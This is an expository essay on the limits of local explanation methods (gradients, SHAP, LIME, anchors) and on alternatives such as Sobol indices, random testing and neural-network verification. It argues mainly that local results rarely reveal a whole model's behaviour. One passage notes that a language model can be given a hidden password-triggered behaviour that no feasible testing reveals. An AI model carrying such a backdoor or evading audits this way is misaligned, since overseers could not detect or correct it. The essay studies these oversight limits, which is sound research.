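Much of this disagreement could arise even if every method were correct. Take the linear model f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 10). The gradient is (2, 1), which ranks x₁ first. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) give scores of 2 and 10, which rank x₂ first. Both rankings are right because the methods measure different things. Krishna and colleagues found the same split on their tables, where the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad but poorly with integrated gradients.

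Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects the numbers to match, but 24 of the 25 data scientists already knew they wouldn't. They still wanted the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, and 19 of them treated a difference in sign as a disagreement. Someone deciding what to tell a rejected borrower needs to know what each method measures.

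Later work has looked for the causes. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses simulated data to study how the choice of baseline and the way people display scores lead to misreadings. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to interactions and dependence between inputs, and searches for regions where the explanations agree. In its toy example, the input x₄ only adds 2x₄ to the output, but its explanation still depends on whether the method accounts for x₄'s correlation with x₃.

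*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies a single explanation method, SHAP, to different types of model that make the same predictions, and finds that the explanations still differ. Correlated inputs make such differences hard to avoid. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, one trained model may rely mostly on the first and another on the second, so a faithful ranking of the inputs has to differ between the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a theorem about this conflict and notes that SHAP does not cause it, because SHAP calculates the right scores for each model.

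*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods explain them in the same way. This would reduce some confusion, but methods that agree can still all be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* warns. SHAP and integrated gradients agree exactly about the overwatered field. People who control a model can also deliberately make its explanations misleading.

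Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations to find out how they chose between them. Participants chose SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that included it. They often justified their choices by citing a method's theory or publication date, or by saying that an explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two suggested measuring something, such as how closely each explanation matched the model.

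## Why local results do not add up to global knowledge

Even if someone solved all these problems, so that every local explanation was correct about its neighbourhood, many of them together might still not describe the whole model. Each one covers only inputs near the case it explains, and the model may follow a different rule elsewhere.

Take an image classifier that recognises dolphins in one of two ways. It calculates b, the share of the picture that is blue, and s, how closely the animal's outline matches a dolphin's. Both run from 0 to 1. Its score is

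f = b, if b is above 0.5

f = s, otherwise

and it answers "dolphin" when the score is above 0.5. In a photograph that is mostly sea, slightly more blue raises the score and a slightly different outline does nothing. An investigator who probed a thousand photographs of dolphins at sea would get this explanation a thousand times, and it would be right every time. The obvious conclusion is that the model only detects blue. Someone who believed that would predict that the model can't recognise a dolphin stranded on a beach, when in fact it would judge that picture entirely by the animal's shape.

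Larger changes don't necessarily help. If the investigator greyed out the whole sea, the model would rely on shape instead and still answer "dolphin" if the outline was a good match. An investigator who recorded only the answer might conclude that the background didn't matter. One photograph of a dolphin on sand would reveal more than the last 999 photographs of the sea, but the investigator would have to think to try it.

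Local results do add up to global knowledge when someone knows how many regions the model has and where they lie. ARC could describe its 10-parameter network completely with six linear formulas because the researchers worked out the six regions from the network's weights. A person who can only run the model doesn't have a list of its regions.

### Changing one input at a time

People who build simulations have long argued about a version of this problem. They use sensitivity analysis to work out how much of the uncertainty in a model's output comes from each uncertain input. They usually set every input to its central value, move one up and down, put it back, and go on to the next.

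Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, used geometry to argue that this explores very little. Give each of d inputs a range of length 1. The possible combinations then fill a square if there are two inputs, a cube if there are three, and a higher-dimensional cube if there are more. Moving one input away from the centre covers a distance of at most ½, so every probe stays inside a ball of radius ½ that just touches the faces of the cube. For an even number of inputs, the ball's share of the cube is

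π^(d/2) / (2^d · (d/2)!)

| Number of inputs | Share of combinations inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 6 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 12 | 0.03% |

Even these figures overstate what the probes cover, because the probes lie only on the d lines that cross at the centre. Most of the cube's volume is in its corners, where several inputs are far from their central values at once. With ten inputs, a corner is about 1.58 from the centre, more than three times as far as any probe.

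An analyst who changes one input at a time from a central point can miss interactions between inputs. Suppose a model outputs x₁x₂, and both inputs range from −0.5 to 0.5. If the analyst starts at (0, 0), changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, because the other input is still 0. The analyst would conclude that neither input matters, although together they can move the output anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25. Saltelli (2016) compares relying on this method to "total blindness" about what a model does when its inputs can move freely.

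*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed highly cited papers published between 2012 and 2017 in 19 fields. Of the 280 papers in the review, 34 per cent changed one input at a time. Another 41 per cent used global methods, which move several inputs together or repeat the local probes at many different points. The other 25 per cent had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. In Earth and planetary sciences, where large simulations are common, 11 of 43 papers used global methods and 13 changed one input at a time.

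The paper's abstract gives the share of inadequate analyses as 42 per cent. Its conclusion gives a share of up to 65 per cent, or just over 20 per cent if every model that might have been linear was in fact linear. The plain count of 34 per cent is easier to interpret. The title also overstates the evidence, since an analyst can use a poor method and still reach a correct result.

Analysts have practical reasons for moving one input at a time. They know which input caused any change they see, and the simulation is less likely to crash. Saltelli and colleagues consider the crashes a reason to move several inputs at once, because people who do so usually find errors in their models.

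The main weakness of changing one input at a time is that it never moves two inputs together, so its results can't show whether the inputs interact. The geometric argument against it is weaker, because any finite set of points has zero volume, and a thousand randomly scattered probes fill none of the cube either. If a model with ten inputs is linear, 11 runs describe it completely, however little of the cube they occupy. Saltelli and colleagues accept that the method is adequate for linear models, but they could confirm that a model was linear in only 7 per cent of the papers.

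Local explanations of many real cases avoid much of this problem because they start from different points. In the model x₁x₂, the effect of raising x₁ depends on x₂, and an investigator would notice this after explaining a few cases with different values of x₂. But each explanation applies only to its own neighbourhood, and some neighbourhoods contain hardly any other cases.

### How much one explanation covers

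Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, treat a local explanation as a region R around a case and a simple rule g that is meant to match the model f inside it. They describe each explanation with two numbers:

local loss = P( g(z) ≠ f(z), given that z is in R )

local mass = P( z is in R )

Here z is a case drawn at random from those the model is used on. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that the model rejects people with debts above $10,000 and incomes below $30,000. If 2 per cent of applicants fit that description and the model rejects 97 per cent of them, the explanation has a local mass of 0.02 and a local loss of 0.03.

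A low local loss is easy to achieve by shrinking the region. A rule that repeats the model's answer is never wrong if the region contains only the original case, but it is also useless. If the region grows to include every case, the rule has to stand in for the whole model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that researchers have rarely measured local mass, the share of cases a region covers, although the method that produces anchors uses it to choose between rules.

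Local mass limits how many cases a collection of explanations can cover. Covering every case takes at least a thousand explanations if each covers at most one case in a thousand, and at least a billion if each covers at most one in a billion. It takes more if their regions overlap.

Local explanations are also hard for outsiders to check. Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications and gives every applicant an explanation. The company might prefer explanations that make its hiring look fair. An auditor collects the details, decisions and explanations of 10,000 applicants, but can't run the model. To check one explanation, the auditor needs other applicants who fall inside its region. If the region's local mass, the share of applicants who fall inside it, is one in a thousand, there will be about ten. If it is one in a million, there will usually be none, and the auditor will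 have no way to tell a true explanation from an invented one.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly as

1 / λ

where λ is the smallest local mass of any of the explanations. The auditor's task is to estimate what share of the explanations have a local loss above some acceptable limit. For almost any population of cases, and however the auditor analyses the data, there is some model and set of explanations for which a much smaller sample gives an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time. They also describe an auditing method that needs a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, multiplied by a factor that depends on how precise the estimate has to be.

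An auditor with only one or two applicants in each region might hope to combine weak evidence from thousands of regions. A simple example shows why this can fail. Suppose the acceptable limit is 15 per cent, and compare two companies:

- At company A, every explanation is wrong about 10 per cent of the applicants in its region.
- At company B, half the explanations are wrong about 20 per cent of the applicants in their regions, and the other half are never wrong.

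None of company A's explanations exceed the limit, while half of company B's do. But if the auditor can check only one other applicant per region, a tenth of the checks will fail at either company. With two applicants per region, the auditor could eventually tell the companies apart, because both checks would fail in 1 per cent of regions at A and 2 per cent at B. The proof constructs harder cases, where the auditor learns nothing without checking some larger number of applicants per region.

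These are worst-case results, so particular companies may be easier to audit. The makers of a model are also in a much better position than the auditor, because they can invent as many cases inside a region as they like and run the model on them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model than the public has, and that groups of users can't do the audit by pooling their decisions and explanations. But extra access only makes each explanation easier to check. It doesn't enlarge the region the explanation covers, so even the makers need an enormous number of explanations if each has a tiny local mass.

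Nobody can do this calculation for SHAP. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave SHAP out of their analysis because it is unclear what region a set of SHAP scores describes.

### Three spheres

The model and the form of the explanation determine how small the regions have to be. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which a very simple model requires tiny regions. The cases are divided equally among three spheres with the same centre: one of radius 1, one slightly smaller and one slightly larger. The model answers "no" on the middle sphere and "yes" on the other two. An explanation consists of a ball-shaped region and a linear rule, which puts a flat boundary between "yes" and "no".

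Take a case on the outer sphere. A small enough ball around it contains only other parts of the outer sphere, where the answer is always "yes", so the explanation is perfect. A larger ball also takes in parts of the other spheres. Because the spheres are curved, a flat boundary can't separate them, much as a flat cut through an onion passes through several layers. With suitable gaps between the spheres, any such explanation either gets at least a sixth of the cases in its region wrong or covers at most

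3^(1−d)

of all the cases, where d is the number of inputs.

| Number of inputs | Most that an accurate explanation can cover |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 case in 9 |
| 10 | 1 case in about 20,000 |
| 20 | 1 case in about 1.2 billion |

The number of inputs, d, matters so much because a small patch of a sphere covers a share of the surface roughly proportional to the patch's width raised to the power d − 1. Making the patch a third as wide therefore makes its share 9 times smaller with three inputs and 19,683 times smaller with ten.

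With ten inputs, covering the outer sphere alone would take at least 6,561 accurate explanations. A person who read all of them might still not discover the model's one-sentence rule, which is to answer "no" if the distance from the centre is exactly 1 and "yes" otherwise.

The model in this example is easy to understand but hard to explain with linear rules in the original inputs. If the investigator also measured each case's distance from the centre, a single explanation would cover every case, but they would have little reason to measure it unless they already suspected that it mattered. Changing the shape of the region doesn't necessarily help, since Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that similar examples exist for anchors, which use boxes instead of balls.

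### Larger and false, or smaller and almost empty

The same trade-off affects smooth models that curve gently. If an investigator approximates such a model with a linear formula inside a neighbourhood of radius r, the largest error is roughly proportional to r². If the cases are spread evenly in k dimensions, the share of them inside the neighbourhood is roughly proportional to rᵏ. Halving the radius therefore divides the error by about four, but it divides the share of cases by about 2ᵏ, which is 4 in two dimensions, 1,024 in ten and about 10³⁰ in a hundred.

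When the input has many dimensions, the investigator has to choose between an explanation that is wrong about many of the cases it covers and one that covers almost no case except the original. Extra computing power doesn't remove this choice, because testing more altered copies only gives a more precise estimate of the best linear formula for a neighbourhood, and no linear formula can match a curve exactly.

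Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that popular explanations of photographs have extremely small local masses. SmoothGrad, for example, gives every pixel a score, and a picture of the scores often follows the outlines in the photograph. Nobody would expect those scores, used as a linear formula, to classify a different photograph correctly. Anchors for photographs have a similar problem, because the altered copies they cover are collages that no camera would produce. This argument rests on how the explanations look, and measurements of local mass would be stronger evidence. For tables with few inputs, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that anchors can be useful and possible to check.

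People who receive a LIME explanation usually can't tell which side of the trade-off it is on, because the list of coefficients doesn't include the size of the neighbourhood.

### Behaviour that no probe reaches

Two credit models could be identical except that the second approves anyone whose stated income ends in 7413. For every other applicant, the models give the same score, and that score responds in the same way to small enough changes. So for nearly every applicant, a correct local explanation of one model is also correct for the other. The local slopes don't help an investigator find the exception either, because just outside it they are the same in both models.

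If one applicant in 10,000 has such an income, an investigator who tests 1,000 random applicants has about a 90 per cent chance of missing them all. A larger random sample can show that exceptions are rare among similar cases, which is enough for many purposes. But a model that answers a billion requests a day would meet a one-in-a-million condition about a thousand times a day, and whether that matters depends on what the model does in those cases.

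Some methods can't find certain exceptions, no matter how many times someone runs them. Suppose a language model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular password. Deleting sentences from ordinary prompts, as ContextCite does, will never add the password. Guessing is unlikely to find it either, because there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-word passwords in a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant behaviour that no feasible number of queries will reveal.

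Exceptions can also arise unplanned. Scientists simulated an ice age with the climate model CESM2 and found that the model was too sensitive, which its standard runs had not revealed. They had a reason to try that climate, and evidence from the real ice age to compare with the result. Without that knowledge, an investigator would have had to find those conditions by luck among all the climates the model could simulate.

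### Do real cases make the problem smaller?

A defender of local methods can reply that most possible inputs never occur. A picture made of random pixels looks like static, and no 20-year-old borrower has spent 30 years in the same job. Models also often give similar outputs for similar cases. If real cases occupy only a small part of the input space and the model's output changes gradually there, a manageable number of probes might be enough.

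This is a good reply to the figures about cubes and balls, because unexplored parts of the cube don't matter if no real case falls there. It is weaker against Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, whose definition of local mass already counts only real cases. The spheres in their three-sphere example have no thickness, so the cases on them occupy no volume, yet accurate explanations still cover almost none of those cases.

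Local results cover more of the real cases when those cases vary in only a few independent ways. With ten inputs, cases that lie on a sphere can still vary in nine ways. But if three underlying quantities determined all thousand inputs of a model, halving the radius of a neighbourhood would reduce its coverage by a factor of 8 instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

In such a model, smoothness could turn local results into global knowledge. Suppose the output never changes by more than L per unit of distance. Then the output at any point within a distance r of a tested point differs from the tested output by at most L·r. Suppose also that the real cases fill a k-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Dividing each side into ten and testing the middle of every small cube would give the output for every real case to within a known margin. This takes 10ᵏ runs, which is a thousand for three dimensions and ten billion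 for ten.

In practice, investigators rarely know k or L for a trained network. The limit L has to hold everywhere, including in any small region where the model behaves unusually, so checking that the model is smooth in most places isn't enough to establish it. The dolphin classifier's score can jump when slightly less than half the picture is blue, and image classifiers can change their answers after alterations too small for a person to see.

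The reply also depends on future cases resembling past ones. Someone who tests the dolphin classifier on a large random sample of tourists' photographs can learn how well it will do on more photographs like those. If a rescue service then used the classifier to find stranded dolphins after a storm, nearly every picture that mattered would depend on the part of the model that the sample had barely tested.

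## What must be added to learn about the whole model

How much a local result reveals about the rest of a model depends on what the investigator already knows about the model's form. If the rescue service knew that the dolphin classifier applied one weighted sum to every picture, the tourists' photographs might be enough to work out how it treats a beach. Without that knowledge, the photographs would not settle the question.

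Günther and colleagues made this idea precise in a paper now titled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They start with all the functions the model could be, given what the investigator knows, and keep those that give the right output for the case. They call an explanation informative if ruling out the functions that conflict with it leaves a less complex set.

### Measuring what remains possible

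Their measure is Rademacher complexity, which is a set's ability to fit random labels. Pick n inputs at random and toss a coin for each to label it +1 or −1. Score each function by multiplying its output for every input by that input's label and averaging the results. The complexity is the best score any function in the set achieves, averaged over many repetitions:

R = E [ max over f of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

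Here σᵢ is the label of input xᵢ. A set with only one function has a complexity of 0, because its matches and misses cancel out on average. A set with two functions, one that always outputs 1 and one that always outputs −1, has a complexity of 0.5 on two inputs. Half the time the two labels agree and one of the functions scores 1. Otherwise both score 0. If outputs must lie between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1.

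For very flexible sets of functions, Günther and colleagues proved that the usual local explanations don't lower this number at all:

- *Gradients.* Take a smooth function that fits the random labels. Bending it very close to the case can give it any slope there without changing its output at any labelled input.
- *Counterfactuals.* A function flexible enough to fit n labelled inputs can also fit one more, the counterfactual.
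- *SHAP.* The scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one value with the case. A deep enough decision tree can fit the labels inside regions so small that they contain no such inputs and barely affect the average.
- *Anchors that allow exceptions.* A deep tree can give any answers to the labelled inputs inside the anchor's region, again using tiny regions, and still keep the same share of exceptions.

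Adding more local explanations doesn't help. Günther and colleagues say that their negative results hold for any number of explanations, since a function can bend near a thousand inputs as easily as near one. The SHAP result holds even for additive models whose parts are deep trees, so it doesn't depend on interactions between features.

The gradient's guarantee about small enough steps still holds, but it covers a neighbourhood of unknown size, which may contain no realistic case except the original.

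I think the negative results are less damaging than they seem, because they assume such broad sets of functions. Nobody expects a trained network to be an arbitrary smooth function, and Günther and colleagues cite accurate image classifiers with low curvature. But someone who wants to rely on an explanation has to say which functions they have ruled out, and why. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine using current local explanations for audits or high-risk decisions unless a developer can vouch for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability.

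### Conditions that make explanations informative

Gradients become informative about the whole model if both the slope and the rate at which it changes have known limits. SHAP scores, anchors and counterfactuals become informative for decision trees of limited depth. A tree three questions deep has at most eight end points. One must match the case being explained, so at most seven remain to fit random labels, or six if the explanation is a counterfactual.

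An explanation can also be informative about very flexible models if it comes with a guarantee for a whole region. An anchor with no exceptions gives such a guarantee. So does a counterfactual that is the nearest input with a different answer, because every closer input must get the original answer. In practice, programs that find counterfactuals usually search nearby and return one that may not be the nearest.

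A model with one input shows how such a limit works. Suppose its output is 0.6 at the probed input, its slope there is 0.1, and its curvature (the rate at which the slope changes) is never more than 0.4 in either direction. If the input changes by t, the output is at least

0.6 + 0.1t − 0.2t²

| Change in the input | Lowest possible output |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 |

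If a lender approves anyone with an output of at least 0.5, this one probe guarantees approval if the input rises by up to 1 or falls by up to 0.5. Without the limit on curvature, the probe wouldn't show the result of any particular change, because the output could drop to 0 just beyond the probed input.

A limit on the slope alone would not make the gradient useful. If the investigator knew only that the slope never exceeds 0.4 in size, the output could start falling at that rate almost immediately. It would be certain to stay above 0.5 only for changes smaller than 0.25, and knowing the measured slope of 0.1 would not widen that range.

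Probing can't establish a limit on how fast a model's output can change, so the limit has to come from the model's design or from a calculation with its parameters. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that such limits are a poor fit for language models. The limits multiply from layer to layer, so if each of 30 layers could double a change, the limit for the whole network would allow a change to grow about a billionfold. Training a network to obey a tight limit makes it less accurate. The limit also applies to changes in the lists of numbers that represent words, which isn't the same as limiting the effect of changing a word.

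"Informative" is also a yes-or-no property, so a gradient that rules out almost nothing counts as informative, just like one that completely identifies a linear model. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future work.

### Sobol indices

Variance-based sensitivity analysis doesn't start from a single case. It lets every input vary over its range and asks how much of the output's variance (its average squared distance from its mean) involves each input. The results are called Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. If the inputs vary independently, each input has two:

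first-order index = Var( E[f | xᵢ] ) / Var(f)

total index = E( Var[f | all inputs except xᵢ] ) / Var(f)

The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone fixed xᵢ. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if someone fixed all the other inputs. Any difference between them comes from interactions.

The function f = x₁x₂, with both inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, has a gradient of zero at the centre. Its first-order indices are also zero, because the output averages 0 when either input is fixed. But the variance of the output is 1/9. With x₂ fixed, the remaining variance is x₂²/3, which also averages 1/9, so the total index of x₁ is 1. By symmetry, the total index of x₂ is also 1. The total indices add up to 2 because each includes the whole interaction.

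Analysts can estimate a total index by changing one input at a time, if they do so from many random starting points. They replace xᵢ with a new random value, square the change in the output, and average over the starting points. Half this average, divided by the variance of the output, is the estimate. With ten inputs and 1,000 starting points, this takes 11,000 runs, which is easy for a credit model but may be impossible for a slow climate simulation.

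The indices depend on the ranges the analyst chooses. If both inputs of x₁x₂ run from 0 to 1 instead, each has a first-order index of about 0.43 and a total index of about 0.57. The indices also don't show whether an input raises or lowers the output. And they can miss rare exceptions, because an exception that flips a yes-or-no answer in 1 of 10,000 cases changes the variance by at most about 0.0001.

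A total index of exactly zero would mean that an input practically never matters, which no local probe can show. An estimate of zero from a finite sample is weaker evidence.

### What random testing buys

Suppose a tester runs a model on n inputs drawn at random from those it will meet, and none of them causes a failure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 0.1 per cent, the chance of 3,000 trials without a failure is about 5 per cent. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

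This bound is the same whatever the model's form or size. But it applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, so it does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker, and it assumes that the tester can recognise a failure. It also does not rule out rare failures. A model that fails once in 10,000 cases has a 74 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials.

Knowing the model's form can replace many trials. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a hidden model ever uses a particular input, such as a postcode. Random testing could require thousands of pairs of cases that differ only in the postcode.

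One query is enough if the auditor knows that the model is a linear classifier and the company returns the true nearest counterfactual. Suppose the model approves anyone for whom 3x₁ + 4x₃ is at least 25, and x₂ is the postcode. For an applicant with inputs (0, 7, 0), the nearest approved input is (3, 7, 4). For a linear classifier, the nearest counterfactual changes each input in proportion to its weight. Since x₂ didn't change, its weight is zero, so the model doesn't use the postcode for any applicant.

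The same explanation would establish almost nothing about an arbitrary model. Anchors are less useful to this auditor even if the model is linear, because in the worst case they contain no more information than the answers. In experiments, though, Yadav and colleagues found that typical anchors substantially reduced the number of queries.

### Simple stand-ins for the whole model

An investigator can also fit a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to a complex model's outputs over a large sample of cases. The simple model, called a global surrogate, gives people a rule they can read, and the investigator can estimate how often it agrees with the complex model by comparing the two on a fresh random sample. The method only requires running the complex model, so that model's size doesn't limit it directly.

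A surrogate can agree with a model on almost every input and still miss a large part of how the model works. If 99 per cent of the photographs in a sample are mostly sea, a surrogate that always outputs "dolphin" agrees with the dolphin classifier at least 99 per cent of the time. But it omits the shape rule, which decides every picture taken on a beach. A surrogate that checks both blue and shape would match the classifier exactly, but the investigator would need enough beach photographs to discover the shape rule.

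Agarwal and colleagues propose a surrogate for language models called a weighted automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads each word. They describe how to build one for a network with a single attention layer, but large language models have dozens. The method fills a table with the network's output for every combination of an opening and an ending up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and openings and endings of at most two words each, the table would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries.

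They also offer a test of whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same probabilities as some weighted automaton. But if the differences in probability add up to 0.01, the model could still produce harmful text 0.5 per cent of the time even if the automaton never did.

#### Choosing which local explanations to read

In their 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed SP-LIME (for "submodular pick"), a way to choose a few local explanations for a person to read. The investigator first explains many cases. Features with large weights in many explanations count as important. To cover as much of this importance as possible with a small set of cases, a computer adds one case at a time, always choosing the one whose explanation covers the most importance not yet covered.

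If blue appears in a thousand explanations of the dolphin classifier and shape appears in one, SP-LIME would select one of each, which is better than reading a random handful. But explaining a thousand cases with 5,000 altered copies each takes 5 million runs of the classifier, and SP-LIME can't select a beach photograph if the collection has none.

Choosing cases by the features they cover can also miss an interaction. For f = x₁x₂, an accurate explanation at (1, 1) has a slope of 1 for both inputs, so this case alone covers both features. At (1, −1) the slope for x₁ is −1, but adding this case would cover no new features. Someone who read only the first explanation would think that raising x₁ always raises the output, when it lowers the output whenever x₂ is negative.

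### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification tries to prove that a property, such as "no change of this size alters the answer", holds for every input in a region. Proving this by running the model would generally require trying every input, so verifiers work from the network's parameters.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the main approach, which calculates a range that must contain each value inside the network. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and a small network calculates

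y₁ = x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ − x₂

z = y₁ + y₂

The simplest method finds that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, which gives a range of −4 to 4 for z. This range is correct but too loose, because z equals 2x₁ and so always lies between −2 and 2. The simple method therefore can't prove that z never exceeds 3, and returns "unknown". A method that tracks how y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs gets the exact range, which proves that z never exceeds 3.

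The verifier can also split the region and check each piece separately. Halving the ranges of x₁ and x₂ gives four smaller squares, and in each of them even the simple method shows that z is at most 3. Repeated splitting eventually settles questions about many kinds of network, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

Memory is another obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the settings the verifier adjusts to tighten its ranges took up about 1.5 gigabytes for a network with only about 1.5 megabytes of parameters. The largest network for which they report a complete proof was an image classifier with about 95 megabytes of parameters.

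Most of these proofs are also local. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) says that tools for proving robustness around a chosen input can handle thousands of neurons, while earlier tools for proving it over the whole input space could handle at most tens. The global problem is harder because the verifier has to compare two runs of the network for every possible pair of similar inputs. The paper offers a faster method for a version of the global problem limited to inputs on which the network is confident enough. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), which also addresses global robustness, notes that most existing work is local.

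#### How large the networks are

An annual competition gives some idea of the size of the networks researchers try to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists an image classifier with 138 million parameters among that year's networks. The questions about this classifier ranged from the effect of changing one pixel to the effect of slightly changing all 150,528 inputs. Teams could test their tools on these networks, but the networks' sizes don't show what the tools managed to prove.

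The competition's dedicated test of vision transformers, which are related to the networks behind language models, used networks with at most 76,000 parameters. Its designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. A language model with a hundred billion parameters is more than a million times larger. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) says that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge.

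Verification is most useful for learning about a whole model when the model has few inputs and people can write down what it should do. The competition included a collision-detection network with five inputs and 13,000 parameters. Other networks estimated how long an aircraft component would last, and some of the tasks were to check whether the estimate stayed within an expected range whenever sensor readings fell within given limits.

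A proof about a network may also fail to cover the program that people run. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, which uses exact real numbers, from the deployed one, which rounds them. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1.

For large language models, researchers settle for narrower guarantees. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates rigorous bounds on the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. For example, if the examined answers have a total probability of 0.72, and the harmful ones have a total probability of 0.02, the probability of harm lies between 0.02 and 0.30. A different prompt needs a new calculation. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) reports statistical guarantees for models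 including Llama 8B, which has about eight billion parameters, but only for certain tasks and to a limited extent.

### Comparing and combining the methods

| Method | What it assumes | What people learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient with a curvature limit | The limit is correct | A guaranteed range of outputs near one case | Behaviour farther away |
| Sobol indices | Known ranges and, usually, independent inputs | How much each input matters overall, including through interactions | Directions of effects, rare exceptions |
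| Random testing | Future inputs come from the same source, and testers can recognise failures | An upper limit on the failure rate | Which inputs fail, and why |
| Global surrogate | A simple rule can come close to the model | An approximate rule and how often it agrees | Where else the rule is wrong |
| SP-LIME | The local explanations are accurate and the cases varied | A few examples that cover the main features | Regions with no examples, effects that change direction |
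| Formal verification | Access to the parameters and a precisely stated property | Whether the property holds throughout a region, if the verifier finishes | Behaviour outside the region, properties nobody stated |

Random sampling is especially useful in combination with the other methods. Suppose an investigator draws 1,000 cases at random and a verifier proves for 900 of them that no small change alters the model's answer. The investigator can then be 95 per cent confident that the verifier would succeed for between about 88 and 92 per cent of all cases from the same source, including those nobody has examined. This doesn't require checking enough neighbourhoods to cover them all. But to find out whether the verifier would succeed on a particular new case, someone would still have to run it on that case.
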